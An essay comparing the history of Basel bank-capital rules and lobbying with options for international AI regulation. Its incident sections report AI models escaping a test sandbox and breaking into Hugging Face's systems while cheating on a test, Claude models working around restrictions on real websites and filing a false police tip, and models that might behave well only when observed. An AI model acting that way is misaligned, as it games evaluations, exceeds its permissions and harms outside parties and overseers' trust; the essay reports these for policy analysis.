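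The timing fits Lall's argument well, but it does not prove that lobbying was the cause. Banks were getting around the old weights, which gave the Committee its own reason to replace them. The IIF also got less than it wanted. It had asked the Committee to recognise banks' own credit risk models, but the Committee accepted only certain estimates, which it fed into a formula it controlled.

Young (2012) examined the same negotiations in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, using archives and interviews with people involved in Basel II. He agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access but found that access did not always bring influence. Sometimes their influence made the rules stricter. For instance, a bank that has already paid for expensive risk systems might favour tough conditions for using internal models because those conditions keep competitors out.

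Kevin Young studied lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level in *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010). He found that success depended strongly on whether businesses disagreed with one another, and that no single condition guaranteed it. If he is right, hearing from rival firms helps protect regulators from industry influence, which is a greater danger when the firms with the best information all want the same thing. Small banks did disagree with large ones over Basel II, but they learned about the proposal too late to change much in the accord itself.

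Tarullo emphasized momentum more than lobbying. Large banks seemed to regard Basel II as a bargain in which they invested in better systems and regulators lowered their capital requirements. About 9,000 smaller American banks then wanted reductions too, to compete, and regulators started planning lighter rules for them. American banks also saw Europe moving ahead. An official there had reportedly promoted the accord as saving European banks €80–120 billion of capital. The regulators never explained why lower capital would be desirable, and Tarullo worried that their main aim had become finishing the accord.

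Tarullo's account probably best explains why the Committee went ahead after seeing the impact studies, and Lall's explains how the banks' estimates got into the accord. There is less evidence that regulators knowingly gave up the public's interest, which the word "capture" suggests. Each American impact study surprised the regulators who ran it. They had adopted a method whose effects they could not predict, and they depended on the banks to tell them what it would do.

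Lall's broader prediction, that any Basel III was "doomed" for the same reasons, has not held up well. The large banks' early access to Basel II did not give them permanent control of the Committee. The Committee raised the minimum for common equity and later restricted internal models, and the large banks' capital ratios rose.

### The danger of sharing a mistake

Even a committee free of industry influence can make a mistake, and an international standard spreads that mistake to many countries. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that regulators cannot know in advance which rules will work. When many countries adopt the same rule, she argued, their banks respond in similar ways and may get into trouble at the same time. She would let a country depart from the Basel standards if other members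 reviewed the departure and monitored its effects on the wider system.

With a risk weight of 7% for AAA securities, a bank needs only €0.56 million of capital for €100 million of securities, so a loss of less than 1% uses up that capital. If one country sets the weight too low, its own banks will buy too many of the securities, but if every country with large banks does so, there may be few healthy banks left to buy them when prices fall.

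The 2007–09 crisis is an imperfect test of Romano's argument because most American banks were still under the older rules, and they lost heavily on mortgage securities anyway. Canada also limited its banks' total borrowing (a leverage ratio), and none of its large banks failed. There were other reasons for Canada's success, but a second rule based on a different principle can protect banks when the first one is wrong. The Basel standards were minimums, so countries could add such a rule. Tarullo reported that Federal Reserve officials suggested in 2005 that the American leverage ratio would eventually be dropped, but backed off after protests from Congress.

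Tarullo's *Banking on Basel* (2008) treats the value of extensive harmonisation and the soundness of Basel II's method as separate questions. The same distinction is useful for AI. If ten governments approve models using one shared hacking test, developers will make sure their models pass it, and all ten governments will miss whatever the test misses. An early AI standard is likely to have such gaps because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, there is still no settled science of testing frontier models.

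An AI committee could reduce this danger by letting each country use different tests for the same dangerous abilities, but regulators would then find it harder to rely on one another's approvals. A reasonable compromise would be to use some shared tests and have each institute design others that it keeps secret.

### What AI regulators can see

Bank supervisors were in a much stronger position in 1999 than AI safety institutes are today. American regulators had examiners working inside the largest banks and a legal right to inspect their records. They also had their own economists, including Michael Gordy of the Federal Reserve, who did the theoretical work behind the Basel II formula. They still could not predict the formula's effects, and Tarullo doubted whether they had enough specialists to check every bank's models.

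AI safety institutes usually need a developer's permission to examine its model. Nguyen and colleagues say companies grant access at their own discretion, for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An institute that is too critical or too slow may worry that it won't be invited back. The EU's AI Office can demand information by law, but its officials still need to know what to ask for.

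Much of the relevant knowledge is also hard to hand over. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that details of training and testing are either company secrets or things insiders know from experience and have never written down. A government therefore needs people who have done similar work, and it has to compete with the companies to hire them.

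In 2025 Britain's institute advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 a year, a very high salary for the British civil service, while Anthropic was offering research engineers more than $300,000, plus shares. The ordinary American civil service scale stopped at about $195,000, but the Federal Reserve sets its own pay. Britain started its institute's predecessor with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024.

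Governments also have far less computing power than AI companies. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced chips, which many researchers share. xAI had around 200,000 at its Memphis site that year. Testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one, so this shortage is probably a smaller problem than access or staff. It matters more if a government wants to study how a dangerous ability arises during training or repeat a company's experiment.

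METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot about an AI company, but the public may see little of what it learns. METR, which had access to internal company data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

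Anthropic's reason for withholding material is plausible, and bank supervisors also keep what they learn about a bank confidential. But a supervisor can act on that information by making the bank raise more capital, and can share it with a foreign supervisor under an agreement between them. METR cannot require anything of Anthropic. A foreign government that reads the assessment has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the best evidence for them, and Anthropic decided what to remove.

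Outside access was still valuable. METR also concluded that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so a government that relied on the company's account would have underestimated it too. Tarullo had a similar worry about Basel II. Bank models were proprietary, so American regulators might be unable to tell whether foreign supervisors were checking them properly.

### How to borrow expertise

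The quickest remedy is secondment, in which companies lend their staff to the regulator. Thomas suggests that researchers from AI companies could sit on the technical committees that write audit rules. The IIF's working groups similarly helped the Basel Committee's specialists draft parts of Basel II. But people who expect to return to their employer may go easy on it without meaning to. Nguyen and colleagues would give company staff the narrower job of building shared testing tools, and would pair this with a career path for professional evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest. That seems safer, because an engineer from OpenAI can help build a realistic computer network for a hacking test without deciding how many successful break-ins are too many.

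Regulators could also use independent testers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a body such as RAND, which has experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Such testers can be more independent than seconded staff, but only if their income does not depend on pleasing the companies they test.

Nguyen and colleagues call the credit rating system before 2008 the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluation. A bank that wanted to sell mortgage securities chose and paid the agency that rated them, and could go to another agency if it expected a poor rating. The agencies gave AAA ratings to many securities that later lost much of their value. Basel II made the damage worse by tying capital requirements to ratings, so a rating that was too high also lowered the capital that banks had to hold against the securities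 they bought.

A compulsory levy avoids part of this problem. If every large developer has to pay a fee set by law, and a public body chooses who tests each model, a tester does not lose business by giving a bad result. A levy would also let the regulator pay competitive salaries. FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, has a $1.3 billion budget from industry fees, according to Thomas. But Nguyen and colleagues would use industry money for testing equipment and similar infrastructure, and keep it away from the people who decide what counts as safe.

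Funding regulators through fees is riskier when companies can choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American agency that was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and was known for being lenient. Countrywide was in serious financial trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the agency. Countries that compete to attract AI developers could create the same incentive to be lenient.

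Industry bodies have failed in other ways. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading costs high for investors. The dealers' own association was supposed to supervise them. Thomas reports that the scandal led the government to require more public members on the boards of such bodies. He argues that supervision would be easier in AI, where there might be only a dozen companies to watch. But a dozen companies can coordinate more easily than thousands, and each would have far more political influence than an ordinary broker.

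Legally required access to companies' models would help most, because the other remedies depend on it. A well-paid tester can learn little about a model the company refuses to show. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreements that tie several years of funding to several years of access, including to unreleased models that companies use internally. A law would be stronger, since a company could not let it expire. But it would apply in only one country, so a committee would need rules for sharing confidential results, and the United States and China would probably share very little.

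Tarullo wanted regulators to wait until at least one Basel II impact study had confirmed their predictions. An AI committee could also run its draft tests on existing models, compare different testers' results, and publish as much as security allowed before anyone adopted the standard. If the committee let developers use their own risk estimates, it should limit how far a favourable estimate could reduce their obligations, as the output floor is meant to do for banks.

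## Did the financial rules need a crisis, and has AI had one?

Most of the big steps in international financial regulation followed a crisis. Governments set up or rebuilt a committee within months, but took years to agree on a capital standard:

| Crisis | International response | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Herstatt fails, June 1974 | Governors decide to create the Basel Committee, September 1974 | Under 3 months |
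| Mexico's debt crisis, August 1982 | First capital accord, July 1988 | 6 years |
| Regulators close BCCI, July 1991 | Minimum standards for supervising international banks, 1992 | About 1 year |
| Asian crisis, from July 1997 | Financial Stability Forum, February 1999 | 19 months |
| Global crisis, September 2008 | FSB, April 2009 | 7 months |
| Global crisis, September 2008 | Basel III, December 2010 | 27 months |

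The dates alone prove little, because financial crises are common. The years from 1987 to 1998 also included a stock market crash, a European currency crisis, a second crisis in Mexico, the collapse of the British bank Barings and a Russian default. A rule published in a random month of that period would usually have followed some crisis by less than three years. Some crises also lead to no new standard. More than three years after Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Basel Committee has made no change comparable to Basel III.

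Official documents from the time are better evidence. When the governors announced the new committee in 1974, they singled out banks' foreign exchange positions. Such positions had just ruined Herstatt. The American law of 1983 dealt with foreign lending, soon after loans to Latin America had gone bad.

Despite its title, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* calls the globalisation of finance the main driver of change. Supervisors from the six EEC countries formed a working group in 1969, five years before Herstatt failed, and were soon discussing banks' foreign subsidiaries and ways to measure solvency. American banks' capital ratios fell fastest between 1971 and 1973, also before Herstatt's failure. Since the problem had been growing for years and some supervisors had noticed it, the crises probably affected when governments acted more than whether they eventually would.

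### Rules without a crisis

The Basel Committee wrote two of its major standards without a crisis to prompt them. In April 1993 it proposed that banks hold capital against losses on the securities and currencies they trade. Large banks objected to the draft's fixed charges, and in 1995 the Committee agreed to let them use their own models. It published the final text, the market risk amendment, in January 1996. The collapse of Barings in February 1995, after one trader's losses in Singapore, may have added some urgency, but the Committee had already been working on the standard for almost two years.

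Under the amendment, a bank estimated the loss it expected to exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods, and multiplied that estimate by at least three to get its capital requirement. A bank with an estimate of €10 million needed at least €30 million of capital. It could reduce this amount by improving its model, or by switching to one that merely made its risk look smaller.

Basel II is the second exception. The Committee started it mainly because banks had learned to get around the 1988 accord, although it also came soon after the Asian crisis and several bank failures in Japan.

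In both cases a committee with experienced staff already existed, so nobody had to persuade governments to create one. Large banks also wanted part of the Committee's offer, because using internal models could lower their capital requirements. The Committee sharply raised requirements for banks' ordinary business in 2010, after a crisis.

The Committee's standard on cryptoassets is a partial counterexample to the idea that financial rules need a crisis. The Committee first consulted on it in 2021 and finished it in December 2022, after crashes in the crypto market that had mostly spared large banks. Under the standard, a bank with €1 million of bitcoin needs €1 million of capital. That is very strict, but most banks had little to lose because they owned little or no bitcoin. The Committee has since begun reviewing the standard.

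An AI committee could therefore probably agree on some rules without a disaster, most easily those that developers already want. It would be harder to agree on rules that burden developers, such as one requiring a longer delay before release.

### What a crisis changes

A crisis can prove that a harm is real, show that it crosses borders, and make it risky for the officials in charge to delay, but it doesn't always do all three.

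When Herstatt failed, banks abroad lost money because of a decision in Germany, and no supervisor could dismiss the danger as theoretical. But few voters outside Germany had any reason to care, so officials faced few consequences for moving slowly, and a common capital requirement took another thirteen years.

After 1982, US officials came under pressure to act because Congress wanted stricter bank regulation in return for approving money for the IMF. Japan's officials were under no such pressure at home. By late 2008, governments in most of the countries with large banks were paying for rescues or guarantees, and heads of government took over the negotiations.

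### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It limited access to about 40 companies so they could start repairing their systems.

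The following week, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that many of them wanted to talk only about AI, even though there was a war in the Middle East to discuss. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said everybody wanted a framework but she did not think one existed.

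Mythos proved that a dangerous ability was real. Anthropic was not alone in finding the model impressive, as JPMorgan's chief executive said it had shown many weaknesses that needed fixing. But nobody had used it to rob a bank or stop a payment system. Martin (2026) reported on 1 September in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that software companies were issuing more patches but that widespread attacks through the newly disclosed flaws had not appeared. That may mean the early warning worked, but it also means governments have not seen the kind of losses that Herstatt caused.

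The evidence that the danger crosses borders was stronger, because banks everywhere use the same operating systems. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) reports that the G7's finance chiefs discussed an international framework for governing AI, on the grounds that no country could handle Mythos alone. One person familiar with the talks said there was support for exploring the idea but no clear way forward.

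The Star also explained that the FSB had mostly stayed out of cyber risks because some members were reluctant to speak openly in a group that includes China. When Herstatt failed, supervisors could share what they knew about bad currency trades without helping an enemy, but a list of cyber weaknesses in a country's banks would be useful to anyone planning to attack them.

Governments instead competed for access to the model. Several European regulators and banks complained in April that they had not been able to test it. The European Commission announced an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). At the G7 summit later that month, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also told their finance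 officials to study how such models could affect financial stability. A trusted-partner scheme would help allies defend themselves, but it would not set a minimum standard for developers in every country.

The announcement about Mythos helped change the White House's position, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the order explicitly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The administration soon used export controls to restrict particular models anyway, so it was willing to compel developers case by case before it had a general rule.

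### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the models were trying to cheat on the test and took information that improved their scores. Hugging Face had gone to the police before anyone knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

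This incident comes closer to Herstatt than Mythos does, because there was a victim. The models also did something their developer had not intended, a risk that people had often treated as theoretical. But the immediate damage was limited, and the public still lacks basic details, such as how long the models were running and what instructions they had. Several experts told Booth they could not judge how serious the incident was without such details.

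The incident is weaker evidence of cross-border harm, since both companies are based in the United States. A clearer case came a month earlier, when an OpenAI model entered the website with Australian Medicare statistics, but it seems to have done little damage.

OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the break-in, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

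Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, a Democrat and a Republican proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI. These were national responses to what lawmakers saw as a problem with an American company, much as Congress first dealt with the debt crisis by regulating American banks.

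### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one case from July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Someone marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. According to Fortune, the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

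The October report adds little proof of harm beyond the Hugging Face case, but it is better evidence that such incidents happen at more than one company. Martin had already mentioned unauthorised actions against outside systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. A bank supervisor who learned that four institutions had made the same kind of mistake would suspect an industry-wide problem.

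### Has delay become costly?

None of these events caused voters losses that they could blame on an official. The events did make it harder for politicians to do nothing, though the politicians' motives were mixed. People with knowledge of the Senate's bipartisan talks said the talks owed most to the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

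That same day Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised stronger internal controls, outside auditors to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of making the steps law. A White House task force has since told developers to hire their auditors by 31 December.

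By early December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It has only one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect after an 18-month delay.

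This is not slow by the standards of finance. Congress passed the 1983 Act 15 months after Mexico's announcement. If it took as long after OpenAI's disclosure, it would pass an AI law in October 2027. An international standard took almost five more years after the 1983 Act, and governments have so far agreed on much less about AI. The closest they have come is the channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, which is more like the exchange of information that followed Herstatt than the 1988 accord. The two governments were already discussing AI in May, so the summer's incidents cannot be the only reason for the agreement.

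### Can AI wait for its Herstatt?

Herstatt was at most a mid-sized bank. Its failure disrupted currency markets, but other banks absorbed the losses and business recovered. Even in 2008, governments could lend to banks, guarantee deposits and put public money into them. The recession did lasting damage to many people, but regulators had the chance to write better rules afterwards.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that trial and error cannot work for dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the error. The argument applies to AI if a model could help someone release a deadly engineered virus, or could escape human control and stay out of reach. A government can replace money that a bank has lost, but it cannot recall a virus or every copy of a model. If the first large AI failure is of this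 kind, a government that waited for it before agreeing on rules may be unable to correct the mistake.

One reply is that governments can learn from near misses. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but by the end of the year American power companies had set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants.

Near misses do not always lead to stricter rules. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 financial firms to put $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose collapse might have spread losses throughout the markets. The rescue worked, and in 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, although these contracts had been central to the fund's business. Similar contracts contributed to AIG's collapse in 2008.

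A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that each serious AI incident has some chance of being irreversible, and that each of the others has some chance of leading governments to adopt rules that work. The chance that the irreversible incident comes before the rules is then:

| Chance that an incident is irreversible | 2% of near misses lead to rules | 10% lead to rules | 50% lead to rules |
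|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 85% | 53% | 18% |

If *c* is the chance that an incident is irreversible and *t* the chance that a near miss leads to rules, each figure in the table is *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *t*). The numbers are invented, and the real odds would not stay constant, since failures are likely to become more dangerous as models become more capable. But the table shows that having many near misses is not enough unless governments act on a good share of them.

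Rule-makers can act only on the near misses they hear about. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while before July. A legal duty to report smaller incidents would make near misses more useful. It would not help if a model behaved well under observation and first failed visibly when it could already do great damage. Anyone who thinks this is likely has reason to give the near-miss reply much less weight.

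Founding a body early is another way to improve the odds. When the debt crisis began in 1982, the Basel Committee was seven years old, and its members knew one another and had already discussed banks' capital. The Financial Stability Forum had published 67 recommendations by April 2008, five months before the worst of the crisis, so the G20's leaders had something to build on. But the Forum did not prevent the crisis. If the main fear is an irreversible failure, a body that is only ready to respond would act too late, so it would have to get some rules adopted beforehand.

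In April, Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, said that regulators who act too early may miss their target and distort the technology, while those who act too late may find that "things can get out of control." When a harm is reversible, the two errors are about equally bad, and waiting for more evidence can be sensible. But acting too late is much worse when the harm is irreversible. That favours early measures that governments can easily change, such as reporting and testing, over a detailed standard that would be hard to revise.

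### Preparing for the last failure

Rules written after a shock tend to fit that shock. The 1988 accord, written after the Latin American debt crisis, treated most governments outside the OECD as risky borrowers and those inside it as safe. Greece was an OECD member, and European banks later held its bonds with a risk weight of zero under EU rules. In March 2012, private creditors had to give up about 53% of the bonds' face value. Banks using the zero weight had not needed to hold any capital against them.

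Basel III's 30-day liquidity standard was a reasonable precaution after 2008. Silicon Valley Bank was exempt from it, but lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day. That speed means regulators now have to ask whether 30 days is the right period to plan for when people can move their money by phone.

The responses to AI's incidents show the same tendency. The attention to banks' software after Mythos would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. A kill switch could stop a model on its developer's computers but not copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The December bills are broader. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the government limit how fast developers' models gain new abilities, although no incident in 2026 depended on the speed of those gains.

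Roberta Romano, who objected to uniform Basel rules, argued in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that legislators know least about a crisis when they are under the most pressure to act. She wanted financial laws passed in those conditions to expire unless legislators renewed them. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that strict financial laws usually pass only after a crisis, when the public is angry enough to overcome the industry's resistance. If such a law expired a few years later, he argued, the public would no longer be paying attention and the industry could block its renewal.

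Both arguments have merit for AI. A compromise would be to make the regulator's powers permanent but require it to review the detailed tests every few months. An international committee could do the same with its standards, as the Basel Committee did when it kept the 8% minimum in 2010 but changed what counted as capital.

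## Was low public attention what made it work, and can AI still have it?

Coffee argues that strict financial laws need an angry public, which would suggest that the Basel Committee's low profile was a handicap. Eurasia Group saw it as an advantage, and recommended financial bodies as a model for AI partly because they operate largely above normal politics. Low attention probably helped officials agree, but it also helped large banks influence what they agreed on. An AI committee is unlikely to get as little attention, because the public already cares about AI.

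### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011), the best-known account of how firms benefit from public inattention, examines the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters followed these rules, and managers usually got the ones they wanted. Skilled lobbying and deferential legislators helped them more than campaign donations did. In the last chapter, Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

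Suppose a lower risk weight saves each of ten large banks €100 million a year, and adds €10 a year to what each of 100 million taxpayers can expect to pay for future rescues. Both totals are €1 billion a year. Each bank has good reason to hire people who understand the formula, but a taxpayer has little reason to study it to save €10. A legislator who hears only from the banks will probably defer to them. If a bank then fails and voters start asking about risk weights, the legislator has a reason to learn how they work and to keep away from bank lobbyists.

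*Influence, affluence and media salience* tested a similar idea with 183 surveys of lobbyists on 41 EU policy issues. Well-funded groups had more influence, but the size of their advantage depended on how much media coverage an issue received. The lobbyists were judging their own influence, so their answers may be biased.

Culpepper's theory gives anyone who wants stricter AI rules a reason to be wary of a committee that gets little public attention. Its officials could work undisturbed, but they would hear mostly from developers.

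### What the quiet allowed

The Basel Committee meets in private but publishes its drafts, so much of the low public attention it gets comes from a lack of interest rather than secrecy.

Confidential meetings let members speak frankly. A supervisor who admits that a large bank at home is in trouble has to be sure that the bank's depositors will not hear about it. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, point out that the same few officials met repeatedly over long periods, came to trust one another and could draw on that trust in a crisis.

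Low attention also made it easier to compromise. In 1988 American officials let Japanese banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. Congress wanted foreign banks to hold more capital, so officials would probably have found this harder to concede if legislators had been following the talks closely.

The work could also continue after elections. Negotiations on Basel II began under Bill Clinton and ended under George W. Bush, and American regulators took part throughout. Barr and Miller note that the Federal Reserve, in effect the lead American negotiator, does not represent the president and pays its own costs from interest on its securities. The 2023 US capital proposal had become a political issue and was dropped after the next change of president. It is hard to separate the effect of low attention from that of the Fed's independence, because a president has little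 reason to attack an independent agency over rules that few voters have heard of.

### What it cost

Much of what outsiders know about how members behave in these negotiations comes from a leak. The trade publication Risk.net reported the positions that regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan took on Basel II and Basel III. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compared these positions with the banks' published comments.

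The probability that a regulator opposed a proposal rose by 30% when its country's largest banks opposed it. The effect was stronger when the proposal would hurt those banks more than their foreign competitors. Smaller banks had no such influence, even where together they held the larger share of the domestic market. The Committee weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals studied.

Andreas Dombret of Germany's Bundesbank publicly changed position on output floors. In October 2015 Dombret called them "a reasonable approach", but about a year later listed "not introducing an output floor" among Germany's aims for the negotiations.

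Haselmann and colleagues found that regulators supported their largest banks just as much where those banks were less important to the economy, and that this tendency was strongest among regulators who had worked for large banks. This makes it less likely that regulators agreed with these banks for the innocent reason that the banks' health matters to the whole economy. It does not prove that secrecy caused the problem, because there was no committee negotiating in public to compare with. The leaked positions also cover Basel III, so public anger after 2008 did not stop regulators from defending their own banks in private.

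### Did attention make the rules stricter?

Basel II fits Culpepper's theory fairly well. Few voters noticed the negotiations, large banks got involved early, and the regulators' own trials suggested that many of those banks would have lower capital requirements. But in 2001 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, objected that the draft would reduce lending to small businesses, and the Japanese and Italian governments joined the protest. The Committee then lowered the capital requirement for such loans. In this case political attention made the rules looser, because the politicians were defending borrowers.

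The most detailed evidence that attention can make financial rules stricter comes from Pagliari (2013), in *Public Salience and International Financial Regulation*, a study of derivatives, rating agencies and hedge funds. Pagliari counted newspaper articles to measure attention, and traced what regulators and politicians did after each shock:

| Shock | Attention in the United States | International response |
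|---|---|---|
| Derivatives losses in Orange County, 1994 | Rose briefly | Regulators relied on firms to manage their own risks |
| Near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM, 1998 | Rose briefly | Financial Stability Forum rejected direct regulation of hedge funds |
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2001 | Rose more, then faded | Voluntary code for rating agencies |
| Mortgage market turmoil, from summer 2007 | Rose little | More self-regulation |
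| Lehman's failure and the bank bailouts, autumn 2008 | Rose and stayed high | G20 leaders demanded direct regulation of all three |

After the earlier shocks, members of Congress introduced bills and held hearings. Regulators reassured them by asking the industry to improve its own practices, the press turned to other stories, and most of the bills died in committee. American regulators then promoted the same light approach abroad.

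The timing of events in 2007 and 2008 is the strongest evidence for Pagliari's case. Regulators knew by late 2007 that serious mistakes had occurred, but for another year they mostly asked firms to correct themselves. They changed course after governments had spent public money on rescues and voters were furious. Barney Frank, who helped write the American reform law of 2010, said that once the public got engaged, "it blew away the lobbyists". The derivatives industry had called regulation "unnecessary" in 1994, but in 2009 the derivatives dealers' association endorsed the Treasury's bill.

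However, the losses were also much larger by late 2008, and Democrats soon controlled both Congress and the White House. Either could have led to stricter rules even if the public had paid less attention. One of Pagliari's cases also fits the argument badly, since Congress put rating agencies under direct supervision in 2006, when interest in Enron had faded. Attention mostly gave new momentum to proposals that already existed, so someone had to write them while few people were interested.

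Pagliari did not study bank capital, but Basel III followed a broadly similar course. In a dissertation on European lobbying, Commain (2022) notes that it combined demanding new requirements, which the industry had strongly opposed, with important concessions to banks. The output floor is harder to explain, because the Committee agreed on it in 2017, when public anger about the crisis had faded and many European banks were against it. Banks evidently do not always win when public attention is low.

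Regulators' own beliefs may be part of the answer. *Ideas Learning and Reputation* (2022) compares American reforms of banking and asset management between 2008 and 2018. It attributes the strictness of the rules to what regulators thought regulation was for, combined with pressure on their reputations from politicians, industry and civil society. On this view, public anger achieves more when the regulator already believes the industry needs stricter rules.

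### Lobbyists adapt

Public attention does not silence industry either. Woll (2013), in *Lobbying under Pressure*, studied the EU's 2010 hedge fund law. The commissioner responsible had said he would not regulate hedge funds, but France and Germany would support the Commission president's reappointment only if work on a law moved forward. Officials then wrote a draft in record time, copying much of it from existing laws, and even supporters of regulation were unhappy with the result.

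France had a large investment industry that could have accepted lighter rules. But President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted to look tough on finance before the next election and needed Germany as an ally. The French government therefore listened to one group of fund managers, who sold ordinary funds to the public and feared competition from foreign hedge funds. Woll concludes that high public attention determined which lobbyists the government listened to. Members of the European Parliament proposed 1,690 amendments, and the member in charge of the bill met industry representatives 198 times. The final law was weaker than the first draft, but it regulated managers whom EU law had largely left unregulated.

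According to Young (2013), in *Financial industry groups' adaptation to the post‐crisis regulatory environment*, banks and derivatives dealers also changed the timing of their lobbying. Because they could no longer easily block a proposal while officials were writing it, they tried to shape the agenda beforehand by regulating themselves, and afterwards concentrated on when the new rules would start. A rule can look like a defeat for the industry when it is announced and still have no starting date years later, as with Basel's 2017 reforms in the United States.

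AI companies could follow the same strategy. Congress was already discussing binding rules when the leading developers signed their voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The accord may improve safety, but it also gives legislators a reason to wait.

### The banks end the quiet themselves

In November 2023, an advertisement attacking the Federal Reserve's "unnecessary capital rules" ran during a football game that nearly 20 million Americans were watching. According to American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football*, it showed unhappy people at work and looking at the price of milk, and warned that the rules would raise the cost of "everything we buy", but it said nothing about how bank capital works. The advertiser was Center Forward, a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors and declined to name them.

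The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, ran its own campaign under the name "Stop Basel Endgame". One of its slogans was "Good for hedge funds. Bad for working families." American Banker reported that the institute bought print and radio advertisements in Washington and a few other markets, so it was probably trying to reach politicians as much as voters.

The banks had allies outside finance. American Banker's *Walls are closing in on the Basel capital reforms* mentions objections from civil rights advocates and the country's largest public pension fund manager. Pagliari and Young, in *Leveraged Interests*, argue that financial firms gain influence when other businesses join them and lose it when those businesses mobilise against them. In 2023 most organised groups sided with the banks. Latham & Watkins' *Comments on the Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2024) examined 356 comment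 letters, mainly from institutions and community leaders, and found that over 97% opposed the proposal or raised substantial concerns.

The regulators never finished the rule, and they withdrew it in 2026. Donald Trump's election helps explain the withdrawal, but the opposition was already having an effect eight months before the vote, when Jerome Powell promised major changes. Nobody has shown how much the advertising contributed, and the banks were also threatening to sue.

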